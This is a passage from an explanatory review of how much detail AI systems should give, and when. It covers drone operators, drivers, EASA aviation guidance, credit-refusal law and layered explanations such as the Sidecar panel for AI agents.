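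In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants had up to 24 or 30 seconds per decision. In the first, people accepted correct advice 92% of the time with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one. There were 50 missions with each display, and the advice was right on about 40 of them, so the fuller display led to one or two more good decisions. People were no better at rejecting wrong advice with the fuller display, and they were more inclined to agree with the Recommender. In the second, people again accepted more correct advice with the fuller display, and they also made correct decisions faster.

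Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with those of four earlier experiments that used the same or a very similar task. On average, people with the fuller display accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster, and had a lower workload and higher trust. The fuller display did not help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more likely to agree with the advice they were given.

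For the drone's operator, this would mean confirming more real walkers but no fewer sheep. The fuller display did contain evidence of the Recommender's mistakes. If the Recommender had overlooked rain, for example, the bar chart had no rain symbol, but people had to compare the chart with the map to notice. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, a wrong path went through a wall, and nobody missed the error when the path then changed colour.

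People may also decide faster with a fuller display partly because they are less cautious and skip checks. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people could check the advice with a calculator for a small penalty. Those with a fuller display checked less often and were no more accurate. People normally took longer to decide when more money was at stake, but not with the fuller display.

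### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether the extra information replaces work the operator would otherwise have to do. In the vehicle task, someone with the basic display has to read the map, adjust several scores and compare them. The fuller display sets out the calculation, so time spent reading it replaces time spent on arithmetic. In the drone recordings, the information about changes in speed and altitude didn't replace any work, because people still had to look at the video to see whether there was a person.

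Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the effort of checking an explanation with the effort of doing the task alone. The same comparison works in seconds. Extra detail saves an operator time when:

*time to read it + time to check with it < time to reach the same judgment without it*

Practice changes all three of these times. Tatasciore and colleagues gave people about 45 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions before the experiment. Even so, in the second experiment, the fuller display gave no advantage during the first 50 missions. By the last 50, people who had it were faster and more accurate than people with the basic display. The crowd workers who watched the drones finished the whole study, including the introduction, in an average of 13 minutes. They may not have had enough practice for the detail to help.

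The way researchers measured performance probably also contributed. In the vehicle experiments, the advice and reasons stayed on the screen while people made a single decision. In the drone study, people had to describe a changing scene after the video had stopped, which depends much more on memory and on where they had been looking.

Detail can still do harm when users are trained, though. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 qualified US Army aviators on a simulator that gave them several tasks at once. Software estimated their workload and took over tasks when it became too high. In half the sessions, the display showed what the automation was doing and why.

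The fuller display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at multitasking and monitoring the system. When the display left this information out, they understood the situation better and predicted more accurately what would happen next. Trust was not significantly higher with the fuller display. Vogl and colleagues advise showing less by default and adding more only in particular phases of a flight or when the pilot asks.

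These aviators were skilled, but knowing why the software had taken over one task does not help a pilot with the others, and reading the explanation takes attention away from those other tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise note that transparency does not appear to offset the harm done by a second task. An explanation can therefore be useful to an operator with one decision to make but distracting to an operator with four.

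This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A test would have to vary the number of alerts, the time available and the kind of detail within a single task, with people who had practised it. Until then, the drone study is weak evidence that detail itself does harm, and better evidence that two alerts at once leave too little time for checking.

### Before, during or after a car acts

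Drivers have even less time than drone operators. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres every second. A driver who reads at 240 words a minute would travel 42 metres while reading "Cyclist ahead not recognised. Take over." and more than 400 metres while reading a 60-word explanation. These figures are again only illustrative, and they leave out the time the driver needs to look up and brake.

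Drivers want explanations most when they have the least time to read them. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to agree that a near-crash needed an explanation, but agreed less about whether ordinary driving did. A designer can split the explanation in two, giving the driver a warning before or during the manoeuvre and the reasons afterwards, when there is time to read them.

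An explanation has to come before the manoeuvre if it is meant to let somebody change the outcome. In *Explain It for Safety*, Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues propose using such explanations as a safety measure, on a par with better brakes. In their main example, an automated car meets an obstacle. It can brake and still hit the obstacle, drive into the posts at the roadside, or swerve into the opposite lane, where another automated car is approaching.

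They analyse this as a game between the two cars. The cars are in conflict if each could reach all its goals by controlling the other, but no joint plan achieves both cars' goals. The first car needs the other to move aside, while the other's goals are to keep its speed and avoid a road edge it believes is slippery. An explanation can resolve the conflict if it changes what the other car believes or which goals it is prepared to give up.

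The designers therefore ask, for each dangerous situation, whether an ideal explanation would reduce the risk enough. If it would, they work out who needs it, what it must contain and when it must arrive. The recipient may be another car, which needs no reading time. It is much harder to explain something in time to a cyclist who is about to join the road in front of the car. Schwammberger and colleagues have not tested this design method on drivers or cyclists, so they show where an explanation could prevent a crash but not how often it would.

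During the manoeuvre, a person needs an explanation mainly if they may have to act. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues point out that a partly automated car must make its state clear to the driver when it hands back control. In a fully automated car, explanations may serve mostly to provide comfort and build trust. A passenger who cannot take the wheel can find out about the lane change at any time.

Some explanations are worth the time they take when a driver may have to take over. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang cite an experiment by Koo and colleagues on semi-autonomous driving, in which explaining why the car acted was essential for good driving performance. But *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a study of cars that drive themselves under some conditions, warns that too much information can make performance worse. The car needs time to present the information,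 and the driver needs time to process it. The time taken to present it is especially noticeable with speech, because a listener can't skip ahead to the important word.

### Accuracy at the pace of the interaction

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that when a robot shares a space with people, its explanations must keep up with the interaction and also describe how it really made its decision. They argue against using a stock phrase that sounds plausible, which a designer might settle for when time is short.

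Arnold and colleagues give the example of a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and told people not to drop litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police, but the buttons did not do that, and the robot continued on its round. An accurate explanation the next day would have been useless to the bystander. If the robot had immediately announced that it could not contact the police, the bystander could have found a telephone. Arnold and colleagues suggest that such a robot could state its role before anyone asks, so that people hear the explanation when they are not in a hurry.

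They distinguish three things that people may want to know: what caused the robot's action, what the robot was trying to achieve, and which rules or social norms it was following. The answers also create expectations. Someone who hears that a robot is making way for a wheelchair will expect it to keep doing so, and may step forward as a result. If the explanation is only a convenient approximation, that person has acted on a false prediction and has no time to discover the error.

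Arnold and colleagues want robots to represent their goals and norms explicitly while they act. A robot can then explain its behaviour using the same information that produced it, instead of reconstructing a likely reason afterwards. Their paper describes an architecture and algorithms for doing this.

Critics could reply that many useful robots rely on neural networks, for which no such record exists. Arnold and colleagues accept that an opaque program can play chess well without explaining its moves, but they object to lowering the standard of explanation to suit opaque systems when people deal with a robot in person.

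The imaginary drone would only partly meet their standard. Its rule is explicit, so the software can report at once that the drone is descending because the detector found a person with high confidence. It cannot report as quickly, or perhaps at all, why the neural network gave a sheep a score of 0.94. The designers could have the software offer a guess about the animal's shape or warmth, but an operator with a few seconds to decide could not tell that it was a guess.

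## Layered explanations and the rules on level of detail

When a drone flies down at a walker, the operator has seconds to decide what to do, the walker wants to know why it happened, and an investigator has months to find any fault. They need different explanations, and a system that offers only one will fail some of them. Regulators' rules also call for different amounts of detail for different readers. A layered explanation presents one decision at several levels of detail, and the reader or the system can move among them.

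### Aviation: detail to suit the user and the moment

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, which gives detailed guidance on what pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers should learn from an AI system while they work. The paper separately covers the explanations that developers and investigators need.

How much a user needs to know depends first on how much authority the AI has. EASA expects no change in what has to be explained when a cockpit display gets better at detecting nearby aircraft. An assistant that recommends where to divert a flight has to explain enough for the pilot to decide, and a virtual co-pilot has to explain enough for the pilot to argue with it. Someone managing several aircraft from the ground needs enough to override a decision. A fully autonomous flight has no user, so nobody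 needs an explanation during the flight.

Eight objectives then describe what a company seeking approval should do:

| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out which outputs need explaining, and how much |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether the decision is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Set the "level of abstraction" to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system |
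| EXP-14 | Let the user adjust that level, if the system allows customisation |
| EXP-15 | Decide when the explanation will be available |
| EXP-16 | Let the user ask for an explanation or for more detail |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid |

EASA uses "level of abstraction" to mean both the number of arguments in an explanation and the detail in each, so the term combines scale and granularity. A novice may need more of both than an experienced user. In an emergency the explanation should be concise, because a long one is useless if the user can't absorb it. The system can add to it when things are quieter. EASA also recognises that a user who doesn't understand a terse explanation will work less well with the system. It leaves the designer to decide how much detail to give.

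Trust is the most questionable item in EXP-13. EASA reasons that users may accept less detail if they trust the system and ask for more if they don't. That is probably what people want, but if a designer used trust to decide how much detail to show, an operator who trusted a faulty detector too much would get the least evidence against it.

EASA distinguishes four occasions for giving explanations. The first is training, and EASA calls what users learn there "latent explainability" because they can later use it to work out for themselves why the system acted. An explanation should come before an action that affects how the user does their job. For example, the crew need to know before an AI system lowers the undercarriage, because the aircraft will then fly differently. Information with long-term consequences can come during the action. Other explanations can wait until afterwards, and EASA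 sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations.

In such a situation, users have only their training to rely on. Training can't fully replace an on-screen explanation, since the people Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested were less accurate when they used a decision tree from memory.

EASA suggests ways to make an explanation clear, relevant and timely, but none for showing that it is valid. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), from a project developing AI agents to control simulated air traffic over the UK, attempts to fill this gap. It proposes that the agents display their plans in the form controllers already use, and that human assessors judge the agents' planning. Experienced controllers can tell whether a plan is sensible, but a sensible plan may not be the one the agent is following. Assessors could test validity better by comparing the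 plan with the agent's later behaviour, which the simulation logs.

These objectives are non-binding guidance. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they also classify systems by level of authority and include explainability. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the standards to individual parts of aviation.

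In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent, so it would be the more relevant issue for a self-flying drone. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) summarised the requirement in one sentence, saying that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context".

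### People affected by a decision

Pilots train with a system and can ask it for more detail. A person who is refused credit may get only one letter about a system they have never seen, so the law specifies more closely what that letter must contain.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated their creditworthiness too low. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually used to turn the person's data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible.

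A full trace therefore doesn't satisfy this duty, however faithful it is. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual information that researchers test with "what if" questions. If the company argues that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

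In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons. A typical reason is that card balances are too high compared with credit limits. Citing the lender's internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach the required score is not enough. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but its official interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

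The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant gets a short list of coarse items and may not learn what would have changed the decision. The principal reasons also need not be enough on their own to cause a refusal. If ten factors each lowered the score a little, the four on the list might not have led to a refusal by themselves, and an applicant who corrected all four could still score too low because of the other six.

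The EU's AI Act covers three readers of the same high-risk system, a category that includes AI used to assess creditworthiness:

| Article | Reader | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear |
| 14 | The person overseeing it | The means to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it |
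| 86 | A person whom the decision significantly affects | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

The operator needs to know the system's general limits, while the person affected needs to know about one decision. "Concise" and "complete" are also in tension, and the Act does not specify how to balance them.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, amended the Act partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for assessing credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws.

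The position of Article 86 is less clear. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the amendments leave any date they do not specifically address unchanged. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on these systems, the first of which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The right may therefore be in force but hard to use before December 2027.

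### From an agent's log to several levels

To serve all these readers, software has to produce several consistent accounts of one decision. The safest way is to derive them all from the same record. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, summarise a method for this that they published in full in 2025. The method applies to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, the kind Winikoff used for contrastive explanations.

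The agent's log records events such as a new belief, a choice of plan or the start of an action. The method presents these events at up to three levels. If the imaginary drone were such an agent, its descent might look like this:

| Level | Reader | Account of the descent |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | The agent received a detection, updated its belief base, created the goal "inspect", selected a plan, created an intention and triggered the action "descend" |
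| Design | Designer | The agent believed there was a person, adopted the goal of inspecting, formed an intention and descended |
| Domain | Operator | The drone came down to check a possible sighting of the missing walker |

Each level needs its own list of possible events and a rule for linking an event to its cause. Mapping functions connect the levels by building each higher-level event from one or more lower-level ones. For example, several lines about the program's belief base might become one new belief at the design level.

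The rules for finding causes differ between levels, so moving up a level can change the answer to "why?" as well as its wording. At the implementation level, Yan and colleagues explain an event by the nearest goal that belongs to the same intention. A developer who asks why the drone descended would learn that it had the goal "inspect". At the design level, they explain an event by the nearest event that caused it. A designer would learn that the drone had formed an intention, and would have to ask again to learn the goal behind it.

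Yan and colleagues built a working prototype for the implementation and design levels, but not for the domain level, which is the one an operator would use. That level needs knowledge that isn't in the log, such as what a descent means in a search and which procedure calls for it. They suggest taking it from use cases and user stories, in which designers describe what people want from a system before building it. Swartout had the same problem with the digitalis program. The prototype also explains only one agent at a time, so it couldn't show an operator that one drone had moved because of another.

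Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, started from the reader instead. They designed explanations for an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante airport in Spain. They adapted a military model with six layers, the deepest of which takes more than an hour to absorb, and dropped the layers that controllers found unnecessary. Four remained:

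| Layer | What the controller sees | When | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order, with a brief explanation | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | During work, on request | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of every change in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

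Designing for a set reading time is a good idea because the designer has to decide what fits. But these times are targets rather than measurements, and controllers had tried only rough prototypes.

The brief explanations at layer 2 also show how a short layer can leave out the reason for a change. When two aircraft swap places, the controller reads when each should use the runway and which aircraft it now goes before or after. They may have swapped because an arriving aircraft changed speed or another started its engines, but the standard wording doesn't mention either. A controller who wants to know the reason has to open layer 3, which takes up to a minute, whereas adding "arrival slowing" to layer 2 would make it only two words longer.

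### Who chooses the level

EASA describes three ways to choose which layer of an explanation the user sees. The designer can set the level in advance, the user can choose it, or the system can adapt it to the situation within limits the designer has set.

With a fixed level of detail, users always know where to look, and designers can test exactly what users will see. It fails when readers or conditions vary. In one experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a fuller display helped only after people had practised, so the best level for a new operator may no longer suit that person a few weeks later.

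Letting users choose avoids this problem only if they use the control. MYCIN's users could ask for a higher-level summary but seldom did. An operator with two drones descending has no time to change a setting and, like the readers in Winikoff's trial, may be unable to tell whether the amount of detail is right. Users' choices also depend on more than what they need to know. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who work with AI agents, found that how closely they monitored an agent varied with the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue. This gives some reason to expect that a tired operator would turn the detail down just when they were most likely to miss a mistake.

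An adaptive system chooses the level of detail for the user, so it has to guess what they need. The drone interface that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang designed, for example, leaves out the pictures when a drone is confidently wrong. A system that watches the user can also misread them. An operator who ignores an explanation while busy may want it later, but may never notice that the software has stopped showing it. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, suggest that such a system should propose a change and let the user accept or decline it. This would work well between flights, but during a descent the operator would have to read the proposal on top of everything else.

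The three methods can be combined. The designer can set a minimum that always appears, including whatever the user needs to check the decision, such as the picture of the sheep. The user or the software can then decide what else to show, but a tired operator or a wrong guess by the software could not remove that minimum.

### Tests of detail on demand

In interface design, progressive disclosure means showing a little information first and more when the user wants it. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2020) studied how people reacted to a program that estimated the emotion in writing. People expected a version that showed its workings to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. The workings helped them form an idea of how the program operated, but also exposed its errors, which made it seem less accurate.

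Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors, and adding detail later. This may well help people learn a system and feel comfortable with it. But hiding errors would be the wrong simplification for an operator who has to catch mistakes, because relying on a program appropriately includes noticing when it is less accurate than expected. The studies mainly gave reasons for disclosing detail in stages, and did not show that people who receive it that way make better decisions.

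Pu and colleagues tested something closer to a layered explanation. When people ask an AI agent to build a website or make a video, they rarely specify everything, so the agent fills the gaps. Its choices may be in a long reasoning trace, but few people can find them there. In interviews before the test, ten of 12 daily users of agents said they often watched an agent for errors, yet most found its traces illegible. One, who had no technical background, could not evaluate the agent's work at all and "basically" trusted it.

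The researchers built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's own window that shows decisions the agent made that the user did not ask for. Each decision first appears as a short line, such as a note that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes at a shared meal. Clicking the line opens a card with the evidence, in this case the agent's code, and the user can ask about it in a chat. Sidecar also suggests directions to explore, but it can't change the agent's work.

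Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. They rated both experiences from 1 to 7:

| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| My attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| I made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
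| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Sidecar showed 54 decisions and 58 suggestions in total, and people opened 40% of them. Six people discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working and they could still act on it. One realised partway through that the agent was building the wrong game. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

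The main drawback was that mental demand doubled. People welcomed the effort of thinking about the task, but they also had to work out what each item meant and how it related to the agent's work. One person could comfortably think one step ahead until new items arrived while they were still considering the last one. Another, a designer who did not write code, saw accurate information about an algorithm but had no use for it. She wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts. Shortening her explanation wouldn't have helped, because it was at the wrong level.

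How much of people's time Sidecar takes is harder to judge. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without, which is no real difference. With Sidecar, people spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it, so they were reading partly in time they would otherwise have spent on email or shopping. The drone's operator has no spare time during a descent. Because each task had a set length, we can't tell from the study whether Sidecar would help people finish sooner, and Pu and colleagues did not report whether the websites and videos were any better.

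Everyone who had the list of decisions also had the chat and the suggestions, so some of the benefit may have come from those. Five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. Several also paid attention to Sidecar instead of the agent's code, even though the researchers had designed the panel to be easy to ignore. An operator could likewise read about a descent and forget to look at the picture.

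Another approach is to give the detail after the agent has finished. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) proposes displays that let users review the alternatives the agent could have chosen and narrow them down to the outcomes they want. This avoids interrupting users, but it works better for building a website, which the agent can redo, than for booking a flight.

### The drone's rule in layers

The drone's rule is to descend if there is mist and low contrast, or if it detects a person with high confidence. This morning there is mist but good contrast, and the detector reports a person with high confidence. A layered explanation could divide the information like this:

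| When | Reader | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flight | Operator in training | The whole rule, with practice descents for mist as well as for people |
| As the descent starts | Operator | "There is a person and confidence is high", beside a picture with a box around the warm shape |
| If contrast then drops | Operator | The same, plus "It would also descend because of the mist" |
| On request | Operator | All four conditions, with the two that settled the decision marked |
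| After a complaint | Walker below the drone | "It was searching for a missing person and its detector picked you out. It would not have come down if the detector had been less certain." |
| After an accident or fault | Investigator or developer | The log, the original picture, the rule and the exact version of the detector |

The designer would fix what appears when the descent starts, so that no setting can remove the picture. The list of all four conditions stays one click away, because an operator who sees it without asking may think the mist mattered. The European Court's ruling probably wouldn't cover a drone that flies over somebody on a hillside, but the answer given to the walker follows the Court's suggestion by describing what would have changed the result. It leaves out the threshold of 0.80 and the mist.

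A deeper layer of an explanation should add information without contradicting the layers above it. For example, the first layer might say that the drone descends only for people, which is false according to the rule in the training material. Software can catch this kind of mistake by removing the person, varying the other conditions and finding that the drone still descends when there is mist and low contrast.

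It can't check the word "person" in the same way. If the detector has mistaken a sheep for the walker, the log records a person, and every sentence derived from the log repeats the mistake. The layers would then be consistent with one another but all wrong. Only a reader who sees the picture can catch the mistake, and only the operator sees the picture in time to send the drone back up.
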